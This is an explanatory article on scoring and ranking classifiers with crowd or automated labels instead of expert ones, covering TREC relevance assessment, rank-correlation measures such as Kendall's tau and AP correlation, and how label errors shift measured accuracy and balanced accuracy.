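# Ranking classifiers without expert labels: crowd labels, unlabelled data and agreement with expert judgment

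## Why classifiers are ranked without expert labels

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, and a medical classifier might sort chest X-rays by whether they show fluid around the lungs. To measure how well a classifier works, an evaluator runs it on a test set of examples that played no part in building it, then compares its answers with labels, which are the categories that people, or sometimes other programs, have given those examples. To rank several classifiers that do the same job, the evaluator scores them all on the same test set.

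The result depends on who supplies the labels. Expert labels, or gold labels, come from qualified judges, such as radiologists for X-rays or policy specialists for a website's content rules. Evaluators treat them as the standard for checking other evaluation methods. Crowd labels come from non-expert workers, usually several per example. Reference labels are the labels an evaluator scores the classifiers against, whatever their source.

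Classifiers are traditionally evaluated against expert labels, but there are often too few of them. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, looked for a way to score and rank classifiers that scales better than expert labelling and gives similar results. The number of classifiers to compare has grown since then. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, point out that anyone can now download many ready-made classifiers from public repositories, often with very little labelled data to compare them with.

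### From labels to scores

In the simplest case there are two categories, positive and negative. Positive usually means the thing the evaluator is looking for: a disease, a spam email, a post that breaks the rules. A true positive (TP) is a positive example that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive example that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a negative example that it labels negative, and a false positive (FP) is a negative example that it wrongly flags. Five common metrics follow from these four counts:

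- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged examples that really are positive.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive examples that the classifier finds.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of negative examples that it leaves alone.
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2.

"Really" here means "according to the reference labels", so a correct answer can be counted as an error if its reference label is wrong.

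Balanced accuracy is there because plain accuracy misleads when one category is rare. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators found only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. Take 1,000 such posts, of which 27 are unsafe, and three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
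|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 27 | 973 | 0 | 97.3% | undefined | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| B | 20 | 7 | 923 | 50 | 94.3% | 28.6% | 74.1% | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| C | 10 | 17 | 968 | 5 | 97.8% | 66.7% | 37.0% | 99.5% | 68.3% |

Classifier A is useless because it flags nothing, yet it has higher accuracy than B. The order is C, A, B by accuracy and B, C, A by balanced accuracy. Whether B or C is better depends on the job. If flagged posts go to human reviewers, B is probably better, because the reviewers can dismiss its 50 false alarms but will never see the 17 unsafe posts that C misses. If the software deletes posts on its own, C may be safer.

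Real classifiers also rank differently on different metrics. Jung and Lease studied ten classifiers that labelled documents as relevant or not relevant to a search topic, and scored them against expert labels. One classifier had the best recall (91%) but nearly the worst specificity (30%), and tied for seventh on accuracy. Another had the best specificity (64%) and precision and tied for first on accuracy, but its recall of 75% tied for seventh. So an estimate that reproduces the expert order on recall may not reproduce it on specificity.

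### Why expert labels run short

Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, timed eight radiologists, five of them still in training, as they labelled 2,923 written scan reports, filling in 14 fields for each. This took 32.8 hours and cost about €1,230 in wages. That is only 42 cents a report, but the reports were structured and took a median of 40 seconds each, and the wages were those of a German university hospital. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) puts the time of an American radiologist at about $284 an hour. At that rate, the same 32.8 hours would cost around $9,300.

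Harder material takes more people to label. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 specialist radiologists from ten institutions in four countries to build a public benchmark of chest X-rays. Three of them reviewed each of 1,000 images, checking labels that language models had drawn from the written reports. At least two of the three agreed fully with the suggested labels for only 381 images, and the team kept 200 of those. The 200-image test set therefore took 3,000 expert reviews, even with software drafting the labels.

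Expert labels are even harder to collect for rare categories. At the Bluesky rate of 2.7%, an expert must read about 3,700 randomly chosen posts to find 100 unsafe ones. Recall measured on 100 positive examples still has a standard error of up to five percentage points, which is often too large to separate two classifiers whose recall differs by two or three points. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, report that violating content is extremely rare on the image-sharing site and that the specialists who can judge it reliably are expensive and few. Pinterest's policies also change, so the company ties each expert label to a particular version of the policy.

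One response is to let software produce the reference labels and treat them as if experts had written them. Several large public X-ray collections do this by extracting labels from radiologists' reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists checked such labels in two widely used collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of them. The check covered only 120 images per collection because the radiologists had limited time. The sample held equal numbers from six categories, so the result is a poor estimate of agreement across the collections as a whole.

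Experts are fallible too. Wei and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each radiologist agreed with the majority of the three who saw an image. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.62, and 0.48 for one common finding, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). A method that ranks classifiers without experts therefore has to match a standard that would shift somewhat with a different panel.

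### Scoring, ranking and selecting

People evaluate classifiers for different reasons, which place different demands on the labels. Scoring means estimating a metric for one classifier. A hospital needs this if it will only accept a screening tool that misses fewer than 5% of cases. Ranking means putting all the candidates in the right order, which a researcher might do to learn which design choices help. Selecting means finding the best candidate, so mistakes in the order of the others don't matter.

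An estimate can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. Suppose four classifiers have the accuracies in the second column below when experts supply the labels, and three cheaper methods give the estimates in the other columns (all the numbers are invented):

| Classifier | Expert labels | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 74% | 88% | 91% |
| X | 85% | 71% | 89% | 79% |
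| Y | 80% | 68% | 80% | 82% |
| Z | 75% | 65% | 75% | 76% |

Method 1 gets every score wrong by 10 to 16 points but ranks all four classifiers correctly. Method 2 is off by only 1.5 points on average but ranks the wrong classifier first, so a user who relied on it would lose five points of accuracy. Method 3 ranks the best classifier first but puts X and Y in the wrong order.

A classifier's bias is its estimated score minus its expert-based score. The estimates put two classifiers in the right order as long as the weaker one's bias exceeds the stronger one's by less than the true gap between them. Under Method 2, W has a bias of −2 and X a bias of +4. The difference of 6 is larger than the true gap of 5, so X is wrongly ranked above W. Under Method 1 the biases are much larger, from −16 for W to −10 for Z, and they also favour the weaker classifiers. But neighbours in the list differ by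 only 2 points in bias and by 5 in true score, so every pair stays in the right order.

Method 1's numbers are what an evaluator would get, on average, if one reference label in five were wrong at random, independently of the classifiers' mistakes. The estimated accuracy is then 0.2 + 0.6 × the true accuracy, so it always rises when the true accuracy rises. However, the five-point gaps between neighbouring classifiers shrink to three points, and chance can more easily reverse them on a small test set. Bias that favours particular classifiers is more dangerous, for instance when the labels contain the same mistakes that one of the candidates makes.

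So labels that are too poor to give trustworthy scores may still give a trustworthy ranking. Researchers test this by computing correlations between estimated and expert-based results on test sets that have expert labels.

### Shared evaluations and TREC

Such tests need many competing systems, one common test set and a body of expert labels. Shared evaluations supply all of these. Organisers publish a task, many teams submit their systems' output, and the organisers score everything in the same way. Much of the research on evaluating without experts comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), the longest-running shared evaluation in search. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, which began in 1992 (NIST, *About TREC*). In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part, and there were ten tasks, or "tracks" (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval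 Conference*).

In a typical search track, NIST gives teams a collection of documents and a set of topics, which are statements of what a user wants to know. Each team returns a "run", its system's output for every topic, usually a list of documents with the most promising first. NIST hires and trains assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, who then judge which documents are relevant. NIST uses these judgments to rank the runs, although its *TREC Lingo* says that nobody "wins" TREC, and the rules forbid teams from advertising their rank.

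Even TREC cannot have experts label every document. Its first collections already held 500,000 to a million documents. NIST therefore uses pooling: it merges the top-ranked documents from many runs, has assessors judge only that pool, and counts every document outside it as not relevant. This works well as long as the pool contains nearly all the relevant documents. Soboroff and Awad cite a check on one early collection, in which the researcher Justin Zobel rescored each run without the relevant documents that only that run had found. The scores changed by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. But in 2005 the pools were too shallow for a much larger collection. They filled with documents of one type, so the labels were biased against systems that retrieved other types, and the evaluation was invalid.

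Early results from TREC are also somewhat encouraging. Relevance judgments differ between assessors, and the same assessor's judgments change over time, but Soboroff and Awad report that the relative ranking of search methods stays stable when the judgments change. That result concerns replacing one human assessor's judgments with another's, so it may not extend to crowd workers or machines. It also concerns systems that rank documents, whereas a classifier gives each document a separate yes or no, so it is weaker evidence about classifiers than a study of classifiers would be. Jung and Lease's study is valuable because it covers ten classifiers from a 2011 TREC track in which teams had to label documents, and NIST had expert labels to check them against.

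NIST has since made replacing assessors a separate task. Its *Call for Participation* for TREC 2026 announced a track named AutoJudge, in which teams submit relevance labels from language models before the official human judgments are ready. The organisers then rank these automatic judges by how well they correlate with the human judgments.

### What can stand in for the experts

Evaluators who lack expert labels have several other sources of information, and many methods combine them.

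The most direct substitute for expert labels is crowd labels, which cost about £0.41 per example for three labels in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026). A second source is the classifiers' own outputs, since agreement among them is evidence of the right answer. Jung and Lease use the term "blind evaluation" for estimating performance from these outputs without any human labels. Many classifiers also give a confidence score with each answer, and Shanmugam and colleagues combine the scores of several classifiers to estimate how likely each label is for unlabelled examples.

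Language models can also label data. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report cutting Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold when measuring how often users see banned content. Finally, a small sample of expert labels can correct a large quantity of cheaper ones. Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) developed a method for this in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* and use it on working classifiers at Meta.

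## Measuring how well an estimated ranking matches the expert ranking

Suppose a researcher has scored the same classifiers twice, once against expert labels and once with a cheaper method. Jung and Lease use four measures of how well two such sets of results agree: Pearson's r for the scores, and Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and the swap rate for the ranking. The measures can give quite different impressions of the same method. Take five invented classifiers:

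| Classifier | Expert-based score | Expert rank | Estimated score | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | .90 | 1 | .88 | 1 |
| E | .85 | 2 | .80 | 3 |
| F | .80 | 3 | .84 | 2 |
| G | .75 | 4 | .78 | 4 |
| H | .40 | 5 | .50 | 5 |

The estimates put E and F in the wrong order and rank the others correctly.

### The four measures

Pearson's r shows how close the points would lie to a straight line if the researcher plotted estimates against expert-based scores. Write x for a classifier's expert-based score, y for its estimate, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. Then

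r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. In the example, the averages are .74 and .76, the numerator is .1170, and the two sums in the denominator are .1570 and .0904, so r = .98. The value is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a straight line that slopes upward, whatever its slope and starting point. Method 1 in the previous section has an r of exactly 1 although all its estimates were at least 10 points too low, so a high r does not mean that the estimated scores are correct.

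Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on the ranks instead of the scores. When there are no ties it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a classifier's two ranks and n is the number of classifiers. E and F are each one place out, so Σd² = 2 and rho = 1 − 12/120 = .90.

Kendall's tau works on pairs. A pair of classifiers is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, the simplest version, tau-a, is

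tau-a = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Five classifiers make ten pairs. Nine are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is .80. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, interpret tau as 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order in both rankings.

The swap rate is the share of all pairs that are discordant, which is 10% here. Without ties, tau = 1 − 2 × the swap rate, so a tau of .90 means 5% of pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0 means half are.

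In search evaluation, "swap rate" has an older meaning, the probability that two systems change order when the evaluator moves to another test set. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated how likely a different topic set of the same size is to reverse the conclusion about two search methods, given the number of topics and the gap between the two scores. They calculated the rates directly for up to 25 topics and extrapolated beyond that, and the rates were higher than they had expected. The swap rate that Jung and Lease report is instead a count from two existing rankings, so a method could score 0% with a small test set even if half the classifiers would change places on newly drawn examples.

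### One weak classifier can carry the correlation

Dropping classifier H and leaving the other four unchanged lowers Pearson's r from .98 to .76, rho from .90 to .80 and tau from .80 to .67. The swap rate rises from 10% to 17% because the one discordant pair is now one of six instead of one of ten.

H accounts for .0884 of the .1170 in the numerator of r, about three-quarters. It is so far below the others that r mostly reflects the estimate's success in identifying H as bad. H distorts rank measures less because, as Jung and Lease point out, the worst system gets the same lowest rank however bad it is. But it still inflates them, because it adds four pairs that any sensible method will order correctly.

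This matters in practice because shared evaluations often include a broken or very weak entry. One of Jung and Lease's ten classifiers has 37% accuracy on the test set, while the next worst has 53%. Researchers in search evaluation often remove the weakest systems before calculating anything. Urbano and Marrero, in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, drop the bottom quarter of TREC runs in case some are buggy. It would help if studies of classifiers gave the correlation both with and without the outlier.

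### Ties, and what they do to the measures

Differences between neighbouring classifiers in a ranking are often small enough to be due to chance, and it seems unfair to penalise a method for misordering such classifiers. Jung and Lease therefore run a paired t-test on every pair of classifiers, comparing their results on the same examples, and rank one above the other only if the difference is significant.

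This is a problem because "not significantly different" does not carry over from pair to pair. A may be significantly better than C while B is not significantly different from either. Jung and Lease turn the test results into a ranking with Copeland's method, which orders classifiers by their wins minus their losses. A has one win and one tie, so it scores 1, B scores 0 with two ties, and C scores −1 with one tie and one loss. B therefore ranks between A and C even though it does not differ significantly from either. Jung and Lease say they chose the method largely for its simplicity, as finding the best ordering is computationally hard in general.

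Classifiers with equal Copeland scores share a rank. For Spearman's rho, the researcher gives tied classifiers the average of the places they occupy and then calculates Pearson's r on those numbers, as the shortcut formula no longer holds. For Kendall's tau there is a choice. Tau-a keeps all pairs in the denominator, so it cannot reach 1 if either ranking has ties. Tau-b corrects for them:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

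N is the total number of pairs, T₁ the number tied in the expert ranking and T₂ the number tied in the estimated ranking.

Suppose the test set for the five classifiers is so small that only gaps above .12 are significant. (A real test would also depend on which examples each classifier got wrong.) On the expert-based scores, D beats G and H, for a Copeland score of 2. E and F each beat only H and score 1. G beats H but loses to D and scores 0, and H scores −4. The expert ranking is then D, E and F together, G, H. On the estimated scores, no gap among the top four reaches .12, so all four tie for first and H comes last. That leaves four concordant pairs, all involving H, and no discordant ones:

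| | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | tau-a | tau-b | Swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five classifiers | .98 | .90 | .80 | .80 | 10% |
| Without H | .76 | .80 | .67 | .67 | 17% |
| All five, ties from significance tests | .98 | .73 | .40 | .67 | 0% |

The swap rate has improved to 0%, but the evaluator can now learn only that H is bad from the estimates. A method that tied every classifier would also have a swap rate of 0%. So a low swap rate means little without the number of pairs the method left tied, and a tau is hard to interpret if the study doesn't say which version it is.

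### Is one method better than another?

A researcher who has estimated a ranking in several ways will want to know which estimate agrees best with the expert ranking. Jung and Lease argue for testing whether one method's correlation with the expert ranking is significantly higher than another's. The usual significance test only checks whether a correlation differs from zero, and some correlation nearly always exists.

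The two correlations are not independent, because both involve the same expert results and the two methods usually resemble each other. Jung and Lease use a test by the statistician Harold Hotelling that allows for this. Let x be the expert-based results, y and z the results of the two methods, and n the number of items. Then

t = (r_xy − r_xz) × √[(n − 3)(1 + r_yz)] / √(2R)

where R = 1 − r_xy² − r_xz² − r_yz² + 2 × r_xy × r_xz × r_yz. The researcher compares t with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

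In their example, one method correlates .73 with the experts and the other .61, and the methods correlate .66 with each other. With 120 items, this is good evidence that the first method is better (t = 2.38, p = .02). In a study like theirs, however, the items are classifiers, and there are ten. The same three correlations then give t of about 0.58, below the 2.36 or so needed for significance at the 5% level. If the weaker method stayed at .61, the better one would have to reach about .91 to be significantly better. Ten classifiers are enough to show that a method is roughly right, but rarely enough to show which of two decent methods is better.

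Later statisticians advise against Hotelling's version. Hotelling derived the test as if the y and z values would stay fixed from one sample to the next, which is rarely true. E. J. Williams published a correction in 1959, and James Steiger's 1980 review of such tests recommended it:

t = (r_xy − r_xz) × √{(n − 1)(1 + r_yz) / [2R(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_yz)³]}

with r̄ the average of r_xy and r_xz. The extra term underneath always makes t smaller. In the example it hardly matters, since t becomes 2.34 with 120 items and 0.57 with ten. It matters more when the correlations with the experts are very high. With ten classifiers and correlations of .98, .85 and .80, Hotelling's t is 3.28 and Williams's is 2.92.

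Neither formula really suits tau, because both statisticians derived them for Pearson's r and normally distributed scores. An alternative is a bootstrap, in which the researcher redraws the test examples at random many times, recalculates both correlations each time, and counts how often the apparently better method comes out worse. This avoids assuming normality, but it cannot make up for having few classifiers.

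### How far rankings move when the assessor changes

Whether a tau of, say, .85 is good depends on how closely the rankings from two sets of expert labels agree. The classic study, by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, examined systems that rank documents for a search topic. Topics are like a classifier's examples in that a system gets a score on each one and the evaluator averages the scores.

Each of 48 topics from the fourth TREC had three independent sets of relevance judgments, one from a primary assessor and two from secondary assessors (NIST, *Experiment*). There were 14 assessors in total, and some judged more topics than others (NIST, *Experiment 1*). For each topic, the secondary assessors saw at most 200 documents that the primary assessor had marked relevant and 200 that the primary assessor had not, according to Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and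 the Shelf Life of Test Collections*.

The assessors disagreed a lot. Parry and colleagues report overlap values of around 0.4, where overlap is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Voorhees built many alternative label sets by picking one of the three assessors for each topic. The 48 topics give 3⁴⁸ combinations, so she sampled them. She ranked the runs on each label set by mean average precision, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top, and compared the rankings.

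NIST's *Consistency* gives a mean tau of .938 between rankings from different label sets, which corresponds to about 3% of pairs changing order. Results were similar with other measures, query sets and types of assessor, and when a group's judgments replaced one person's. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, concluded that comparisons between systems are stable despite substantial differences in the labels. Parry and colleagues list her result as .890 rather than .938, perhaps because they took it from a different one of her comparisons. Agreement was even higher in related NIST work on question-answering systems. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of .963 between rankings from label sets that each used one judge per question, and .956 between those and rankings from an adjudicated set.

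Voorhees also calculated a swap probability for each pair of systems, which Jung and Lease cite as the source of their swap rate. Parry and colleagues describe it as the share of sampled label sets in which the less frequent winner of the two comes out ahead. It ranges from 0, when one system always wins, to 0.5, when each wins half the time, depending on the assessor. This is closer to the older meaning of "swap rate", except that the assessor changes instead of the topics.

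NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons for the result. First, scores are averaged over many topics, so one assessor's unusual judgments on one topic have little effect. Rankings were still highly correlated with only 25 topics. Second, most topics have a core of documents that all assessors call relevant, and search systems tend to rank those above the marginal ones. Averaging should help with classifiers too. The shared core may help less, because a classifier gains or loses a full point on each marginal document.

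Parry and colleagues repeated the exercise on a modern test collection, the passage-ranking task of the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track. Each of its 43 topics is only a short query with no description of what the user wants, and relevance has four grades instead of two. Eight academics who work on search relabelled part of the collection, with two assigned to each topic. Their overlap with the original assessors was below .2 on the exact grade, and between .45 and .48 when the team reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant. The resulting ranking of search systems still matched the official one fairly well. Tau averaged .879 when only the new annotators supplied labels and .897 when the original labels were included.

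Some systems changed rank much more than the average suggests. Older systems that match keywords mostly kept their places, while systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. Some runs that used GPT-4o fell significantly. The best systems also scored nearly as well as people. When Parry and colleagues treated the new annotators' averaged labels as a search system's output, the labels scored .81 against the official ones, compared with .78 to .80 for the best systems. At that level, the assessors' disagreement may be larger than the differences between the systems.

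### The 0.9 rule

Many researchers treat a tau of 0.9 as the threshold for a good ranking. Based on the assessor experiments, Voorhees proposed in 2001 that rankings with a tau above 0.9 should count as equivalent, and that a tau below 0.8 generally reflects a noticeable change. The reasoning is that if replacing one qualified assessor with another changes the ranking that much, a cheaper method can't be expected to do better. In 2008, Yilmaz and colleagues wrote that most authors who used tau aimed for 0.9 and concluded that their method produced good rankings if it reached that value.

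Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than people had assumed. One difficulty is that tau depends on how spread out the systems' scores are. With a wide spread, most pairs are easy to order and tau will be high. If all the systems are good, the same method with the same errors will get a lower tau, as happened when H was removed from the example.

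The number of errors the .90 threshold allows also depends on the number of classifiers. With five classifiers, one discordant pair gives a tau of .80, so only a perfect ranking passes. With ten, there are 45 pairs, and a method can get two of them wrong (.91) but not three (.87). With 50, it can get 61 pairs wrong and still pass. The threshold comes from work on search systems and human assessors, so it has no special justification for classifiers. Where the labels exist, a better threshold would be the tau between rankings from two expert panels who labelled the same examples.

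### Mistakes at the top of the list

Tau gives every discordant pair the same weight, but an evaluator who wants to pick a classifier cares mostly about the best few. Yilmaz and colleagues compared the official ranking of search systems from the eighth TREC with one based on very few labels, in which assessors judged only the top document from each run. Tau was .733 overall. It was .955 among the ten worst systems and −.378 among the ten best, where 31 of the 45 pairs were in the wrong order. When assessors judged the top six documents from each run, the overall tau rose to .898, almost exactly the pass mark. Yet among the ten best systems it was only .156, with 19 of 45 pairs reversed, so the ranking would have been little better than chance for choosing among them.

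Their alternative, AP correlation, checks each system only against those ranked above it:

tau_AP = [2/(n − 1)] × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

The sum runs from the second place in the estimated ranking to the last, and C(i) is the number of systems above place i that are truly better than the system there. One wrongly ordered pair reduces the term for second place from 1 to 0, but reduces the term for tenth place by only a ninth. Suppose the true order of four classifiers is W, X, Y, Z and an estimate swaps one neighbouring pair. Tau is .67 whichever pair it swaps, but AP correlation is .33 for W and X, .67 for X and Y, and .78 for Y and Z.

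If mistakes are spread evenly over the list, AP correlation and tau are equal on average, so an AP correlation well below tau suggests that the errors are concentrated at the top. AP correlation depends on which ranking the researcher treats as the true one, but this is not a problem when one of them comes from experts. It also ignores the size of the gaps between classifiers, so swapping the top two lowers it by the same amount whether they are nearly identical or ten points apart.

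### Small test sets lower the tau that anyone can reach

Even perfect labels give a noisy ranking if there are few examples. If two classifiers have true accuracies of 82% and 80% and make their mistakes independently, the weaker one will score higher about 13% of the time on 1,000 examples and about 30% of the time on 200.

*STRABLE* (2026) measures this effect for pipelines that make predictions from tables containing text. The benchmark has 108 tables, of which 32 are classification tasks and the rest are regression tasks. Rankings from two separate sets of 54 tables had a tau of about .86, even though label quality was the same. By extrapolation, tau would be about .90 between rankings from two sets of 108 tables. It would be about .93 between the ranking from one set of 108 and the ranking from an unlimited supply of tables, because only the first of these rankings is noisy.

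Programs whose answers vary from run to run add more noise. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ran 20 language models 80 times on every question of four 30-question mathematics competitions. They ranked the models using all 80 runs, then tried to recover that ranking from a single run. The best of 69 ranking methods reached an average tau-b of only .78 to .86, depending on the competition, even though the models, questions and answer key were the same. Under the 0.9 rule, a ranking from a single run would not count as matching the ranking from all 80.

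A tau of .85 against an expert ranking could mean that the non-expert labels are poor, or that the expert ranking rests on too few examples. Urbano and Marrero propose a way to estimate how much of the disagreement is due to sample size. For each pair of systems, they use the difference between the two systems' scores on each topic to estimate the chance that the true order is the reverse of the observed one. They average these chances over all pairs, double the result and subtract it from 1, which gives the expected tau between the observed ranking and the true one. In simulations based on search runs from three TREC years, the estimates were off by about .035 with 50 topics and .065 with ten, and tended to be slightly too high.

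The same calculation works for classifiers, with examples in place of topics. The estimate is not a strict upper limit on tau when the cheap labels and the expert labels cover the same examples, because the chance selection of examples then favours the same classifiers in both rankings. The two rankings can therefore agree closely while both are wrong about which classifier would do better on new data.

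## How errors in the reference labels change scores and ranks

Wrong labels can distort scores and rankings even with unlimited examples, when there is no sampling error. The distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and whether those errors coincide with the classifiers' mistakes.

Two labellers, either of which may be a classifier, are conditionally independent if, given the true label, knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is. Suppose a crowd worker mislabels 10% of the positive examples and a classifier mislabels 20%. If they are conditionally independent, both will be wrong on 2% of the positives. If both are wrong on 8%, they are not conditionally independent, perhaps because the same examples are difficult for both.

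### One error rate for all examples

The mildest case is a set of labels that are wrong at the same rate e everywhere, independently of what the classifiers do. Let a be a classifier's true accuracy. With two categories, its answer matches the reference label when both are right or when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

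As long as e is below 50%, measured accuracy rises with true accuracy and the classifiers keep their order, as they did for Method 1 in the first section, where e was 20%. The measured gap between any two classifiers is their true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. Dorner and Hardt (2024) reach the same result in *Don't Label Twice*, which analyses how to compare two classifiers with unreliable labels.

Label errors mean that the evaluator needs a larger test set. They shrink the measured gap between two classifiers but do not change how often the two disagree, and those disagreements cause the random variation in the gap. To be as sure of the order as with perfect labels, the evaluator needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%. In the earlier example of classifiers with accuracies of 82% and 80%,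 the weaker one came out ahead on 1,000 examples about 13% of the time. With 20% of the labels wrong, this rises to about 25%.

An evaluator who knows the error rate can undo the distortion. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a version for evaluations in which people mark a model's answers as right or wrong. If people accept a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability α, a model with true accuracy θ gets the measured score

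r = sθ + α(1 − θ), so θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

A ranking needs no such correction if s and α are the same for every model, but they may not be. Suppose people accept 95% of right answers. One model is right 70% of the time and people accept 10% of its wrong answers, so it scores 69.5%. Another is right only 65% of the time, but it writes more convincingly and people accept 30% of its wrong answers, so it scores 72.3%.

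### Different error rates for positives and negatives

Labellers often make more mistakes on one category than on the other. A crowd worker who skims through posts will overlook subtle violations more often than invent them. Let π be the share of examples that are truly positive, u the share of positives that carry a negative label, and v the share of negatives that carry a positive one. Assume that the labels are still conditionally independent of each classifier. The formula for a single error rate then applies within each category, with recall as the accuracy on positives and specificity as the accuracy on negatives:

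measured accuracy = πu + (1 − π)v + π(1 − 2u) × recall + (1 − π)(1 − 2v) × specificity

True accuracy is π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity. Label errors add a constant and change the weights on recall and specificity, and the category with more errors loses more weight.

Suppose half the examples are positive, and the labels are wrong for 30% of the positives and none of the negatives. Measured accuracy is then .15 + .2 × recall + .5 × specificity, so recall counts for only 40% as much as specificity instead of counting equally. Take two invented classifiers:

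| Classifier | Recall | Specificity | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | .90 | .70 | .80 | .68 | .73 |
| K | .60 | .90 | .75 | .72 | .69 |

J is better, but K gets the higher measured accuracy because K, like the labels, rarely marks anything as positive. A classifier with both better recall and better specificity would still score higher, provided both of the labels' error rates are below 50%. The ranking can change when one classifier finds more positives and the other raises fewer false alarms. This is common because developers can usually trade one for the other by changing a single threshold.

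Balanced accuracy still ranks J first. To see why, think of it as a comparison of two groups. It equals ½ + ½ × (the share of positives that the classifier flags − the share of negatives that it flags). Label errors mix the groups. Let α now be the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative, and β the share of examples labelled negative that are really positive. Mixing moves the two flag rates towards each other, and the difference between them shrinks to 1 − α − β of its true size, whichever classifier is being scored. Hence

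measured balanced accuracy = (1 − α − β) × true balanced accuracy + (α + β)/2

In the example α is 0 and β is 23%, so every classifier's balanced accuracy moves 23% of the way towards 50%. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the balanced error rate (1 minus balanced accuracy) in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). The same formula holds for AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen negative one, and it also equals an average of balanced accuracies at different thresholds.

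Menon and colleagues show that no other weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates has this protection for all values of α and β. Other metrics preserve the ranking of classifiers only under particular patterns of label error. Plain accuracy does so when the two label-error rates are equal. If only positive items are mislabelled, as with J and K, recall does not change and every classifier's precision falls by the same factor (here to 70% of its true value), so both metrics preserve the ranking.

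Label errors can still greatly shrink the gaps in balanced accuracy between classifiers when positives are rare. Suppose 2.7% of posts are unsafe, the Bluesky rate, and labellers catch every unsafe post but wrongly mark 2% of safe ones as unsafe. Then 42% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, and the gaps shrink to 58% of their true size.

### Errors that the labels share with a classifier

When conditional independence fails, label errors can change the ranking of classifiers under any metric. For this case, Dorner and Hardt consider only the examples on which two classifiers disagree, because an example on which they agree adds the same amount to both scores, whatever its label. Their "gap indicator" is 1 if the label matches the better classifier's answer, −1 if it matches the worse one's, and 0 if the classifiers agree. Its average over the test set is the better classifier's measured accuracy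 minus the worse one's.

Let B be the share of all examples on which only the better classifier is right, and W the share on which only the worse one is. The true gap is B − W. Let q_B and q_W be the chances that the label is correct in these two groups. In the first group a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one −1, which averages to 2q_B − 1. In the second group the signs are reversed. So

expected measured gap = (2q_B − 1) × B − (2q_W − 1) × W

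and the better classifier wins on a large test set only if this is positive. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 12% of examples and the worse one alone on 8%, so the true gap is four points:

| Labels correct where only the better classifier is right | Labels correct where only the worse one is right | Expected measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | +2.4 points |
| 70% | 80% | 0 |
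| 60% | 90% | −4.0 points |

In the last row, the labels are correct on 72% of the disputed examples overall. If they had been correct on 72% of each group, the better classifier would still have led by 1.8 points.

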